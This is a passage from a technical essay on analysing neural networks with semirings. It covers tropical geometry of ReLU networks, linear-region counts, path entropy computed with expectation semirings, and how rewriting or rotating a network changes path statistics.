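Another line of research uses the tropical semiring without backpropagation. It uses tropical geometry to describe the function that the forward pass computes over all inputs, which is possible because the ReLU, $\max(0, u)$, is itself a maximum. The strongest-path method, by contrast, uses maxima in the backward sweep to compare path weights at one input.

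### Tropical polynomials and rational functions

When $\oplus$ is maximum and $\otimes$ is addition, the tropical power $x^a$ is $ax$ in ordinary notation, and division is subtraction. A tropical monomial in $d$ inputs is therefore a linear function, $c + a_1 x_1 + \dots + a_d x_d$, whose coefficients $a_i$ are the whole-number exponents. A tropical polynomial is the maximum of finitely many monomials. For example, $1 \oplus (-2) \otimes x^3$ means $\max(1,\, 3x - 2)$.

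The graph of a tropical polynomial only bends upward, but a network's output can also bend downward because some of its weights are negative. The semiring has no subtraction to express this, so researchers describe networks with tropical rational functions, as *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (2026) explains. A tropical rational function is the tropical quotient of two polynomials, which in ordinary arithmetic is the difference between two maxima.

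Take a network with one input, two ReLU units and an output bias of −1:

$$f(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 3\max(0, x - 1) - 1$$

Moving the factors 2 and 3 inside the maxima, and the bias into the second one, gives

$$f(x) = \underbrace{\max(0,\, 2x)}_{g(x)} - \underbrace{\max(1,\, 3x - 2)}_{h(x)}$$

The breakpoints are $x = 0$, where the first unit switches on, and $x = 1$, where the second does. The slope of $f$ is 0 for $x < 0$, 2 for $0 < x < 1$ and −1 for $x > 1$. The pair $g$ and $h$ isn't unique, since adding $5x$ to both leaves $f$ unchanged.

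### Which functions ReLU networks can compute

Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018) proved in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* that ReLU networks with integer weights and real biases compute exactly the tropical rational functions.

To show that every such network computes one, suppose that the units in some layer already have the form $g - h$. The next layer first takes a weighted sum. A positive weight keeps $g$ and $h$ in their places, and a negative weight swaps them, since $-3(g - h) = 3h - 3g$. The ReLU then gives

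$$\max(0,\, g - h) = \max(g, h) - h$$

which is again a difference of two tropical polynomials. Applying this step layer by layer covers a network of any depth. If we put a ReLU after the output of the example, the result is $\max(1,\, 2x,\, 3x - 2) - \max(1,\, 3x - 2)$. The term 0 from $g$ has dropped out because 1 is always larger.

For the converse, a network must be able to compute any maximum. It can compute the maximum of two terms as $\max(p, q) = q + \max(0,\, p - q)$, and that of a longer list by taking maxima in pairs until one remains. Zhang and colleagues show that $\lceil \log_2 r \rceil + 2$ layers are enough if neither polynomial has more than $r$ terms, so 12 layers are enough for a thousand terms.

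The condition on the weights matters little. Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar call it an artifact of requiring whole-number exponents in *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks* (2024). With real exponents, the same argument covers real weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Arora and colleagues had already proved a version for real weights, in which ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions. The tropical version connects this result to the geometry of polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides.

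Smooth activation functions fall outside the theorem. For the sigmoid, *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks* (2026) uses a different branch of geometry. According to *TropNNC* (Fotopoulos, Maragos and Misiakos, 2024), GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, never differs from it by more than about 0.17. Tropical results can therefore still hold approximately for networks that use GELU.

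### Counting linear regions

A linear region is a part of the input space on which the network computes a single linear function. The example has three. Researchers use the number of regions to measure how complicated a function a network can represent.

Zhang and colleagues bound this number by turning each term $ax + c$ into a point $(a, c)$. A term is the largest somewhere, over more than a single point, only if its point is a corner on the upper side of the polytope around all the points. A ReLU has two terms, so its polytope is a line segment. Adding functions adds their polytopes, and a sum of segments is a shape called a zonotope, whose corners mathematicians already knew how to count. In a network with $d$ inputs, each hidden layer of $n$ units (where $n$ is at least $d$) contributes the factor

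$$1 + n + \binom{n}{2} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$$

The number of regions can't exceed the product of these factors over all the hidden layers.

With one input and two units this gives 1 + 2 = 3 regions, which the example reaches. With two inputs, a layer of three units gives at most 7 regions and two such layers give at most 49, a case that *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) illustrates. Twelve units give at most 79 regions in a single layer and at most 2,401 in four layers of three. Zhang and colleagues wanted to show that tropical geometry could produce such a bound, and they point out that theirs doesn't improve on an earlier one.

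Counting the regions of a particular network exactly is much harder than bounding their number. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless a widely believed conjecture is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard for some definitions of a region. Some algorithms can list all the regions, including a tropical one for networks with skip connections in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025).

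The number of linear regions also depends on how a region is defined. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature. For one small network that computes $\max(-y,\, \min(0, -x))$, three of the definitions give 3 regions, and the others give 4, 5 and 7.

### Active paths

The definitions that give 5 and 7 are based on activation patterns, which record which units are active, meaning that their output is positive. The set of all inputs with the same pattern is an activation region. Within it, each ReLU amounts to multiplication by a fixed 1 or 0. The network then only adds and multiplies by constants, and multiplying everything out gives

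$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i x_i \sum_{p \text{ from } x_i} w(p) \; + \; \sum_{b} b \sum_{p \text{ from } b} w(p)$$

where $b$ runs over the biases, $p$ runs over the active paths to the output, and $w(p)$ is the product of the weights along a path. A path is active if every ReLU on it is. The output is thus an ordinary sum over active paths, just as the gradient is.

At $x = 1.5$ in the example, both units are active. The paths from the input have weights 2 and −3, so they contribute 1.5 × (2 − 3) = −1.5. The second unit's bias of −1 contributes (−1) × (−3) = 3, and the output bias contributes −1. The total is 0.5, which matches the formula for $f$.

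| Input | Active units | Weights of active paths from $x$ | Gradient | Total absolute weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x < 0$ | none | none | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| $0 < x < 1$ | first | 2 | 2 | 2 | $2x - 1$ |
| $x > 1$ | both | 2 and −3 | −1 | 5 | $2 - x$ |

The gradient graph is constant inside each activation region, and so is every statistic that a semiring sweep computes from it. The statistics can jump at the border between regions, even though the output is continuous. As $x$ passes 1, the strongest path in absolute value switches from the first unit to the second, and the total absolute weight rises from 2 to 5. Transformers generally don't have such regions. Attention multiplies values that depend on the input, so any change in the input can change the edge labels.

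The remaining four definitions consider only the function, and the active paths can change within one of their regions. Consider

$$\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x) = x$$

This function has a single linear region and a gradient of 1 everywhere except at the breakpoint, where the units' derivatives are undefined. But the only active path goes through the first unit for positive $x$ and the second for negative $x$. We couldn't determine which unit produced a given output from even a complete description of the function.

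A count of regions is even less useful for explaining a particular prediction, because the count is the same for every input, while the prediction depends on the units and weights in use at one input. One forward pass shows which units are active, and the semiring sweeps can then measure the paths through them without counting regions.

### Decision boundaries

If a network classifies inputs by the sign of $f$, its decision boundary is where $f = 0$, or equivalently where $g = h$. In the example, this happens at $x = 0.5$ and $x = 2$.

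Zhang and colleagues proved that the boundary lies among the breakpoints of $\max(g, h)$. Brandenburg and colleagues identify exactly which breakpoints form the boundary by labelling each term of the maximum according to whether it comes from $g$ or $h$. The boundary consists of the breakpoints where a term from $g$ meets a term from $h$, so it excludes those between two terms of the same function. In the example, $\max(g, h)$ is 1 up to $x = 0.5$, then $2x$ up to $x = 2$, then $3x - 2$. The first and last terms come from $h$ and the middle one from $g$, so both breakpoints belong to the boundary.

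These breakpoints differ from those of $f$ itself, which are at 0 and 1. At $x = 1$, the active paths change but the predicted class does not. The class changes at $x = 0.5$, where the active paths stay the same, so an analysis based on the gradient graph would give identical results for $x = 0.4$ and $x = 0.6$, even though the network puts them in different classes.

Brandenburg and colleagues also studied how the number of classification errors varies with the parameters. For a linear classifier and data that it can separate perfectly, the parameter settings with at most $k$ errors always form one connected set. For tropical rational functions, this set can be disconnected, so moving gradually between two settings in it can require passing through settings with more than $k$ errors.

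### Merging similar units

Fotopoulos and colleagues used the polytopes to make trained networks smaller. Their method, TropNNC, represents each hidden unit by the vector $\lvert c \rvert (\mathbf{a}, b)$, where $\mathbf{a}$ holds its input weights, $b$ is its bias and $c$ is its output weight. For a network with one output, it separates units with positive $c$ from those with negative $c$, clusters similar vectors within each group, and replaces each cluster with one unit whose vector is the sum of the vectors in the cluster.

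For example, $2\max(0, x)$ and $3\max(0, x - 0.1)$ have the vectors (2, 0) and (3, −0.3). Adding the vectors gives (5, −0.3), which represents the single unit $\max(0,\, 5x - 0.3)$. This unit equals the sum of the original two for $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 0.1$, and differs from it by at most 0.12 in between. An earlier tropical method used the cluster's mean, which would have given a slope of 2.5 instead of 5.

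For inputs of length at most $r$, the error in approximating a tropical polynomial is at most $\sqrt{r^2 + 1}$ times the distance between the old and new polytopes, measured where they differ most. When a network has several outputs, merging units requires a compromise, because the merged unit must use the same input weights for every output.

On CIFAR-10, TropNNC reduced a VGG network from 14.7 million parameters to 5.2 million, and accuracy fell from 93.64% to 93.58% without retraining. At 3.6 million parameters, accuracy was still 93.02%, compared with 16.02% for CUP, another clustering method. TropNNC did much worse with ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where removing 6% of the parameters reduced accuracy from 69.75% to 41.65%. Fotopoulos and colleagues suspect that the skip connections are responsible, but haven't confirmed this.

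TropNNC identifies redundant units rather than unimportant ones. It may merge two units that do nearly the same thing even if both lie on strong paths, whereas SynFlow keeps parameters with a large total path weight. TropNNC's success on VGG shows that many units were nearly interchangeable, but not which of them mattered for any given photograph.

### Tropical attention

Tropical algebra can also be part of a network's design. *Tropical Attention* (Hashemi, Teska and colleagues, 2025) replaces the softmax in a transformer with maxima. Softmax gives every token some weight, and these weights tend to even out as the input gets longer. This is a problem for tasks such as finding the $k$-th smallest number in a list, where the network must select one item.

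Their version first takes logarithms of the positive values and computes queries, keys and values using maxima and additions. The score $S_{ij}$ between tokens $i$ and $j$ is minus the distance between query and key, where the distance is the largest entry of their difference minus the smallest. A query of (3, 1) and a key of (2, 2) differ by (1, −1), so the score is −2. The head then computes

$$\max_j \,\big( S_{ij} + \mathbf{v}_j \big)$$

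separately for each entry of the value lists $\mathbf{v}_j$, and exponentiates the results. Unless there is a tie, each entry of the output comes from the value of a single token. The mixing step is therefore concentrated by design.

Hashemi and colleagues proved that such a network can carry out the recursion

$$d_v(t+1) = \max_{u \to v} \,\big( w_{uv} + d_u(t) \big)$$

on any graph without cycles, using one layer per step and one head per node. Starting from 0 at a source and $-\infty$ elsewhere, $d_v(t)$ is the largest total weight of any path with exactly $t$ edges from the source to $v$. If the edge weights are logarithms of absolute derivatives, this is a forward version of the strongest-path sweep. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

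Hashemi and colleagues tested the networks on eleven algorithmic tasks, using longer inputs, larger numbers and deliberately altered inputs. The tropical version beat both softmax versions in 29 of the 33 comparisons. On longer lists in the $k$-th smallest task, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 68%, against 3% for standard attention and 17% for an adaptive softmax. All the tasks were synthetic, and Hashemi and colleagues have not shown that the method works for language or images, where the extra computation could be a serious problem.

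## Path entropy

The strongest path in the running example holds 44% of the total absolute weight $Z$, but this doesn't tell us how the other three paths divide the remaining 56%. Path entropy measures how evenly all the paths share the total. Du and colleagues give each path a probability proportional to the absolute value of its weight $w(p)$, and take the entropy of that distribution:

$$H = -\sum_p \pi_p \log \pi_p, \qquad \pi_p = \frac{\lvert w(p) \rvert}{Z}$$

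With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. It is 0 if one path holds all the weight, and $\log N$ if $N$ paths share it equally. In the running example, the probabilities are 3/9, 1/9, 1/9 and 4/9, which gives 1.21 nats out of a possible $\log 4 = 1.39$. Entropy is easier to interpret as an effective number of paths, $e^H$, which is the number of equally weighted paths that would have the same entropy. Here it is about 3.4.

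Entropy does not depend on the overall scale of the weights. If we multiply every path weight by 0.001, the probabilities stay the same, so a token that barely affects the output can have the same entropy as one that determines it. Entropy also does not depend on the signs of the weights, so paths that cancel one another still count in full.

### Computing the entropy with pairs

The definition seems to require a separate logarithm for each path, which would mean listing them. Splitting the logarithm avoids this:

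$$H = -\sum_p \frac{\lvert w(p) \rvert}{Z} \big( \log \lvert w(p) \rvert - \log Z \big) = \log Z - \frac{R}{Z}, \qquad R = \sum_p \lvert w(p) \rvert \log \lvert w(p) \rvert$$

An ordinary sweep on absolute values gives $Z$. It can't give $R$, because $\lvert w(p) \rvert \log \lvert w(p) \rvert$ is not a product of separate numbers for the edges. The expectation semiring solves this by computing the two totals together, as a pair. Its operations are

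$$(a, b) \oplus (c, d) = (a + c,\; b + d) \qquad\quad (a, b) \otimes (c, d) = (ac,\; ad + bc)$$

with $(0, 0)$ as zero and $(1, 0)$ as one. An edge with local derivative $w$ gets the pair $(\lvert w \rvert,\, \lvert w \rvert \log \lvert w \rvert)$, or $(0, 0)$ if $w = 0$. In the example, the edges with derivative 1 or −1 therefore have the pair (1, 0), the edge $a \to c$ has (3, 3.30) and the edge $b \to d$ has (4, 5.55).

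| Node | Pair | Entropy | Effective number of paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y$, $c$ and $d$ | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| $a$ | (4, 3.30) | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| $b$ | (5, 5.55) | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| $x$ | (9, 8.84) | 1.21 | 3.37 |

The last row gives $H = \log 9 - 8.84/9 = 2.20 - 0.98 = 1.21$.

The table also shows where the entropy comes from. At $x$, the total absolute weight splits between $a$ and $b$ in the ratio 4 to 5, which has entropy 0.69. The average of the entropies at $a$ and $b$, weighted by the same shares, is 0.53. The two values add up to 1.21 if they are summed before rounding, so slightly more than half of the entropy comes from the first branching point.

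### Why the product rule works

Suppose one stretch of a path has absolute weight $u$ and the next has absolute weight $v$. If their pairs have the form $(u, u \log u)$ and $(v, v \log v)$, the multiplication rule gives

$$(uv,\; u \cdot v \log v + v \cdot u \log u) = (uv,\; uv \log uv)$$

This product has the same form. The sweep starts from (1, 0), which is $(1, 1 \log 1)$, so by induction the pair for any complete path is $(\lvert w(p) \rvert,\, \lvert w(p) \rvert \log \lvert w(p) \rvert)$. Adding these pairs over all paths gives $(Z, R)$. The running example hardly tests the rule, because each path has at most one edge whose derivative has an absolute value with a nonzero logarithm. Two consecutive edges with derivatives 3 and 4 would give the product (12, 29.82), which matches $(12, 12 \log 12)$ to two decimal places.

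The rule resembles the product rule for derivatives, and Li and Eisner (2009) explain why in *First- and Second-Order Expectation Semirings*. Dual numbers, which date back to Clifford in 1873, pair a number with its derivative, and multiplying them applies the product rule. Here the derivative is with respect to an exponent $q$. Let $Z(q)$ be the sum of $\lvert w(p) \rvert^q$ over all paths $p$. Then $Z(1) = Z$ and $Z'(1) = R$.

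Eisner introduced the pairs in *Expectation Semirings* (2001) to train finite-state transducers, which are machines that turn one string into another. Training requires the average number of times the machine uses each transition. Eisner gave a transition with probability $p$ and value $v$ the pair $(p, pv)$. Dividing the second total by the first then gives the average, over all paths, of the sum of the values along each path. Du and colleagues cite the longer version, Eisner's *Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Finite-State Transducers* (2002). Li and Eisner extended the method from paths to trees and obtained the entropy by choosing $v = \log p$.

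We can compute other averages by changing the values. In the simplified residual network discussed earlier, each module passed on a quarter as much gradient as its skip connection. If we give each module the value 1 and each skip connection the value 0, each block has the pair (1.25, 0.25) and adds 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 to the average. The average for 54 blocks is therefore 10.8 modules, the same result as the length polynomial gave.

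Du and colleagues are inconsistent about the sign of the second entry. They describe the lift without a minus sign but include one in the equation that follows. They then give the result of the sweep without it, and their final formula, $\log Z - R/Z$, is correct only without the minus sign. If every edge has a minus sign, as in the earlier table of lifts, the sweep returns $-R$, and the last step must add instead of subtracting. Combining the minus sign with the printed formula would give 3.18 nats in the example, which is impossible because the entropy of four paths is at most $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ nats.

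### Entropy from two ordinary sweeps

Li and Eisner also describe a shortcut that doesn't carry pairs through the graph. Each path's logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of its edges, so we can group the terms of $R$ by edge:

$$R = \sum_{\text{edges } e} T_e \log \lvert w_e \rvert$$

Here $T_e$ is the total absolute weight of all paths through $e$. A forward and a backward sweep on absolute values compute it. In the example, only two edges have a non-zero logarithm, so the sum is $3 \log 3 + 4 \log 4 = 8.84$.

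In *Implementing Generalized Backpropagation*, the PyTorch developer expected entropy to need a new type of number. The shortcut needs only ordinary numbers, although the program must still compute the absolute value of every local derivative. Since $T_e$ is also $\lvert w_e \rvert$ times the derivative of $Z$ with respect to $\lvert w_e \rvert$, standard differentiation software can compute it from a program for $Z$. *Efficient Computation of Expectations under Spanning Tree Distributions* (2020) uses the same connection between gradients and averages to compute entropies over trees.

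Storing logarithms prevents overflow and underflow here too, but $R$ may be negative, so Li and Eisner store its sign separately from the logarithm of its absolute value.

### Other effective numbers

Ecologists have the same problem when they describe how individuals in a forest are distributed over species. Ricotta (2024), in *Hill numbers everywhere*, defines the effective number of species as the number of equally abundant species that would have the same diversity. For many common measures of diversity, it takes the form

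$$N_q = \Big( \sum_p \pi_p^{\,q} \Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

where $\pi_p$ is now the share of one path instead of one species. A larger $q$ gives more influence to the strongest paths. At $q = 1$ the formula is undefined, but its limit is $e^H$.

Each of these numbers takes as little computation as the entropy, because an ordinary sweep with $\lvert w \rvert^q$ on each edge returns the sum of $\lvert w(p) \rvert^q$. For $q = 2$, two sweeps are needed, one with $\lvert w \rvert$ on each edge and one with $w^2$. In the running example they return 9 and 27, so the effective number is $9^2/27 = 3$. The earlier estimate of $3 \times 10^{55}$ paths for ResNet-18 was a number of this kind, calculated from the parameters.

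The measures can differ greatly. The last column below is for a graph in which one path has half of the total absolute weight and the other half is split equally among a million paths.

| $q$ | Effective number | Running example | One strong path and a million weak ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of paths with non-zero weight | 4 | 1,000,001 |
| 1 | $e^H$ | 3.37 | 2,000 |
| 2 | $Z^2 / \sum_p w(p)^2$ | 3 | 4 |
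| ∞ | $Z / \max_p \lvert w(p) \rvert$ | 2.25 | 2 |

If we only had the entropy, we would think that the second graph was highly distributed and might not suspect that a single path held half of the weight. With $q = 2$ we would barely notice the million weak paths, which together hold as much weight as that single path. Reporting several values of $q$ takes only a few extra sweeps.

### The gradient of entropy

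It can be useful to know how the entropy would change if we adjusted a parameter $\theta$, for example to train a network to use fewer paths. Li and Eisner's second-order expectation semiring computes this with four numbers for each node. Addition works entry by entry, and multiplication is

$$(p_1, r_1, s_1, t_1) \otimes (p_2, r_2, s_2, t_2) = (p_1 p_2,\;\; p_1 r_2 + p_2 r_1,\;\; p_1 s_2 + p_2 s_1,\;\; p_1 t_2 + p_2 t_1 + r_1 s_2 + r_2 s_1)$$

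The first two entries are the old pair. The last two are its derivatives with respect to $\theta$, and the rule for $t$ comes from differentiating the rule for $r$. If $p$ is the absolute value of an edge's local derivative and $p'$ is the rate at which $p$ changes with $\theta$, the edge's label is $(p,\; p \log p,\; p',\; (1 + \log p)\, p')$. The sweep returns $(Z, R, Z', R')$, and then

$$H' = \frac{Z'}{Z} - \frac{Z R' - R Z'}{Z^2}$$

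If $\theta$ is the 3 on the edge $a \to c$, that edge has the label (3, 3.30, 1, 2.10), and the last two entries are zero on all the other edges. The sweep returns (9, 8.84, 1, 2.10), so $H' = -0.013$. The same calculation for the size of the derivative on $a \to d$, which is 1, gives $H' = +0.109$. Strengthening one path lowers the entropy if the path's share of the total is above $e^{-H}$, or 30% here, and raises it if the share is smaller. The path through $a$ and $c$ has a share of 33%, just above the threshold.

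The semiring can also compute the variance of the log path weights if we set both $r$ and $s$ to $p \log p$ and $t$ to $p (\log p)^2$. The variance is then $t/Z - (r/Z)^2$, which is 0.29 in the example. *Higher-order Derivatives of Weighted Finite-state Machines* (2021) gives a faster algorithm for second-order averages of this type in finite-state machines.

Li and Eisner used the gradient to train a Chinese-to-English translation system. They started with a high-entropy distribution over possible translations and gradually lowered its entropy, to avoid settling on a poor solution too early. This helped on the tuning data but not on the test data.

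In a neural network, the edge labels are themselves derivatives, so finding $p'$ requires differentiating the network twice. The gradient of entropy is still only a list of numbers, one for each parameter. A full table of second derivatives, with an entry for each pair of parameters, is harder to compute. Maene and De Raedt proved that no circuit can compute the corresponding object for logical formulas in linear time.

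### Longer sentences and wider networks

Du and colleagues first tested whether the entropy grows with the size of the graph by running a pretrained BERT on sentences of different lengths. The entropy rose with the number of tokens, as they expected. In a six-layer model, a path from one token to the masked verb can visit any position after each of the first five layers, so a sentence of $n$ tokens allows $n^5$ sequences of positions. Doubling the length multiplies that number by 32, which raises the maximum entropy by about 3.5 nats even if the longer sentence is no harder to process.

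Du and colleagues then trained multilayer perceptrons, which are simple fully connected networks, with hidden layers of various widths. Each example had four random features between 0 and 1, and the label depended only on whether the first was above 0.5. Wider networks had higher entropy even though the task was the same, so higher entropy doesn't mean that a task requires more paths.

The entropy was also consistently higher for the relevant feature than for the other three, especially in wide networks. This comparison is more informative, since all four features have the same number of paths to the output. The difference suggests that the trained networks spread the relevant feature's influence more evenly over their hidden units. But identifying relevant features by their entropy would be risky, because entropy doesn't measure how much influence a feature has.

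Random weights already produce high entropy. Suppose an untrained network has one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units, half of them active, and independent, normally distributed weights with mean zero. Each input then has about 280 effective paths to the output. So I would trust a comparison with an untrained network of the same size more than one with the theoretical maximum.

 Du and colleagues compared trained networks only with one another.

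### Dividing by the logarithm of the path count

One way to correct for size is to divide the entropy by its maximum, $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of paths. The result lies between 0 and 1, and is 0.88 for the running example. This corrects properly for some kinds of depth. If we connect two copies of the running example end to end, the entropy doubles to 2.43. The number of paths rises from 4 to 16, so $\log N$ also doubles and the ratio is still 0.88.

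Widening a graph, by contrast, can raise the ratio even when the same fraction of paths holds all the weight. If two of a graph's four paths share all the weight equally, the ratio is $\log 2 / \log 4 = 0.5$. If each path is then replaced with 1,000 identical copies that divide its weight equally, half of the paths still hold all the weight, but the ratio rises to $\log 2{,}000 / \log 4{,}000 = 0.92$.

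We could instead divide the effective number of paths by the total number, giving $e^H/N$. This fraction stays at 50% when we copy the paths, but it falls from 84% to 71% when we connect two copies of the running example end to end. Neither correction works for both depth and width. In ecology, *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity* (Jost, 2010) shows more generally that diversity can't be split into independent components for the number of species and their evenness.

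The ratio is also easy to misread in large graphs. With a billion paths, a value of 0.5 means about 32,000 effective paths, or 0.003% of the total. $N$ may also include many paths that inactive ReLUs have switched off, which lowers the ratio without changing how the remaining paths share the weight. Comparisons are safest on a fixed graph, with the same architecture and input length.

### Do harder tasks have higher entropy?

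Du and colleagues' main entropy experiment keeps the graph fixed. They expected networks trained on harder tasks to have higher entropy, because harder tasks would require more paths. They trained the same two-layer transformer, with a hidden size of 64 and four attention heads, for 50 epochs on each of several synthetic tasks. Every input was a sequence of 36 numbers, and the network always had 36 possible output classes, even when the task used only two.

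| Task | What the label depends on |
|---|---|
| Contains1 | whether the number 1 occurs |
| ContainsTokenSet | whether every number in a chosen set occurs |
| AdjacentDuplicate | whether any two neighbouring numbers are equal |
| FirstTokenRepeatedImmediately | whether the first two numbers are equal |
| FirstTokenRepeatedLast | whether the first and last numbers are equal |
| BinCountOnes | which of several equal ranges contains the number of 1s |

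ContainsTokenSet tasks vary in the chosen set, and BinCountOnes tasks vary in the number of ranges. With three ranges, for example, BinCountOnes separates sequences into those with up to 12 ones, 13 to 24, and 25 to 36.

They measured difficulty by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the inputs and can use a model to predict the labels. They estimated it by training the network on more and more data and adding up its loss on each new portion. A task the network learns from a few examples has a short description length. They trained with three random seeds per dataset and dropped any run with validation accuracy of 90% or less.

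The results contradicted the hypothesis. Among the two-class tasks, entropy appeared to fall as description length rose. For BinCountOnes, it fell and then rose.

Du and colleagues speculate that a phase change in learning could explain both patterns. A very easy task doesn't require the network to concentrate its computation, so the entropy stays high. A somewhat harder task does, which lowers the entropy. Beyond some threshold of difficulty, the network must use more of its paths, and the entropy rises again.

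The experiment provides little support for this explanation, though it is possible. Du and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results, and without a threshold fixed in advance it can fit a falling, rising or curved trend. The explanation is also about how networks learn, while the experiment compares trained networks. Measuring the entropy throughout training would test it more directly, and Du and colleagues mention computing semiring statistics during training as future work.

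The curve for BinCountOnes could also have a simpler cause. Its harder versions have more classes, and a label with 36 equally likely values takes 5.2 bits to send without a model, compared with 1 bit for two values. Description length therefore rises partly because the labels contain more information. An experiment could separate this effect from difficulty by varying the difficulty of the rule while keeping the number of classes fixed at, say, 12.

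### Attractors in BERT

In the last experiment, Du and colleagues returned to subject-verb agreement to compare easy and hard examples of a single task. They measured difficulty by the number of attractors, the misleading nouns before the verb. They sampled 1,000 sentences, divided evenly between those with one, two, three and four attractors, and computed the entropy for each token in BERT's input.

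Because longer sentences have higher entropy, the researchers sorted the sentences into four groups by length: 10–20, 20–30, 30–40 and 40–50 tokens. Within each group, they found almost no Spearman (rank) correlation between the number of attractors and the average entropy of the tokens.

The groups don't completely remove the effect of length, since a sentence of 20 tokens is twice as long as one of 10 in the same group. If sentences with more attractors also tend to be longer within a group, this would raise the correlation. That could hide a negative correlation, but it can't explain why the expected positive one is missing. Du and colleagues add that the number of attractors may be a poor measure of difficulty. BERT's error rate or its confidence in the correct verb would measure difficulty for BERT more directly.

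## How rewriting the network changes the answer

The entropies in the previous section depend on the computation graph, and the same function can have many graphs. These graphs all give the same ordinary gradient wherever it exists. But rearranging the operations changes the paths, so it can change the path count, the top path and the entropy.

### Splitting an edge

A participant in *Implementing Generalized Backpropagation* gave a minimal example. The functions $y = 2x$ and $y = x + x$ are identical, but $2x$ has one path of weight 2, while $x + x$ has two paths, each of weight 1.

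| Statistic | $y = 2x$ | $y = x + x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Number of paths | 1 | 2 |
| Weight of the top path | 2 | 1 |
| Total absolute weight | 2 | 2 |
| Path entropy | 0 | log 2 |

The total absolute weight agrees here only because both terms of $x + x$ are positive. If we write the function as $y = 1002x - 1000x$, the total is 2,002 and the cancellation ratio falls from 1 to 0.001.

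Suppose we split any edge into $k$ parallel edges of equal weight. A path through it with share $\pi$ of the total becomes $k$ paths with share $\pi/k$ each, which adds $\pi \log k$ to the entropy. The whole graph's entropy therefore rises by $s \log k$, where $s$ is the share of the total absolute weight that passes through the edge. Since $k$ has no upper limit, we can make the entropy as large as we like. We can also make it zero by treating the whole network as one operation with one edge from each input. Splitting an edge end to end, such as replacing the 2 with a 1 followed by a 2, changes only the path's length.

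Software makes such choices whether or not the user notices, for example when a library treats softmax as one operation or as several.

### Rotating and rescaling a hidden layer

A change of coordinates has a similar effect. Suppose a hidden layer has two linear units. The input feeds only unit 1, and only unit 1 feeds the output, both with weight 1. The path through unit 1 has weight 1, and the path through unit 2 has weight 0.

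We can now rotate the hidden layer's coordinates by 45 degrees, adjusting the weights on both sides so that the function stays the same. The two weights into the layer and the two out of it all become $1/\sqrt{2}$, so each path has weight $1/\sqrt{2} \times 1/\sqrt{2} = 1/2$. The gradient is still 1, but the entropy rises from 0 to $\log 2$. For a rotation by an angle $\theta$, the path weights are $\cos^2\theta$ and $\sin^2\theta$, so the entropy can take any value between 0 and $\log 2$.

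Rotation can create paths with non-zero weight where there were none. If the input feeds only unit 1 and the output depends only on unit 2, every path has weight 0. After the same rotation, the two paths have weights 1/2 and −1/2. The gradient is still 0, but the total absolute weight has risen from 0 to 1.

The range is larger in a wider layer. With $d$ linear units, a suitable rotation turns one path of weight 1 into $d$ paths of weight $1/d$. If we pick the rotation at random, the path weights are the squares of the entries of a random unit vector, and the effective number of paths is about $0.48d$, or about 247 for 512 units.

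ReLU units can be rescaled, since $\max(0, cu) = c \max(0, u)$ for any positive $c$, but not arbitrarily rotated, because each unit applies its maximum separately. For example, we can multiply a unit's input weights and bias by 10 and divide its output weights by 10 without changing the function. A path with weight 3 × 1 × 2 then has weight 30 × 1 × 0.2, which is also 6. The same units stay active, so every complete path keeps its weight and every statistic of those paths stays the same.

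Rescaling a unit does change statistics that start at the unit itself. The gradient with respect to the unit's output falls to a tenth of its previous value, as does the weight of the strongest path from the unit onward. A ranking of hidden units by gradient therefore depends on their arbitrary scales, but a ranking by the total weight of the paths *through* each unit does not.

### The residual stream

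In a transformer, every attention block and every MLP block (a small fully connected network applied at each token) adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that we can rotate this stream without changing the model's output. If $Q$ is the rotation matrix, the new weights are

$$\tilde W_{\text{embd}} = W_{\text{embd}} Q, \qquad \tilde W_{\text{in}} = Q^\top W_{\text{in}}, \qquad \tilde W_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} Q, \qquad \tilde W_{\text{head}} = Q^\top W_{\text{head}}$$

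for the embedding, the input and output of each block, and the final prediction. Any biases that a block adds to the stream rotate too. Each block undoes the rotation when it reads from the stream and restores it when it writes back, so the nonlinear operations inside receive the same numbers as before.

The proof requires RMSNorm, a normalization step that divides a vector by its size, because rotation doesn't change that size. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. But Ashkboos and colleagues show that moving the subtraction and scaling into the neighbouring weight matrices converts a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm model. They used this result to compress models by rotating the stream onto its principal components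 and deleting the least important ones.

A trained transformer therefore belongs to a large family of models with identical predictions but different path entropies. However, the coordinates that training produces are not completely arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. After a random rotation, the values almost exactly followed the bell-shaped distribution expected if no coordinate were special.

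Elhage and colleagues ruled out LayerNorm as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding errors. They provisionally concluded that the cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each parameter. According to *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, if we rotate a network's parameters, train it and then undo the rotation, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

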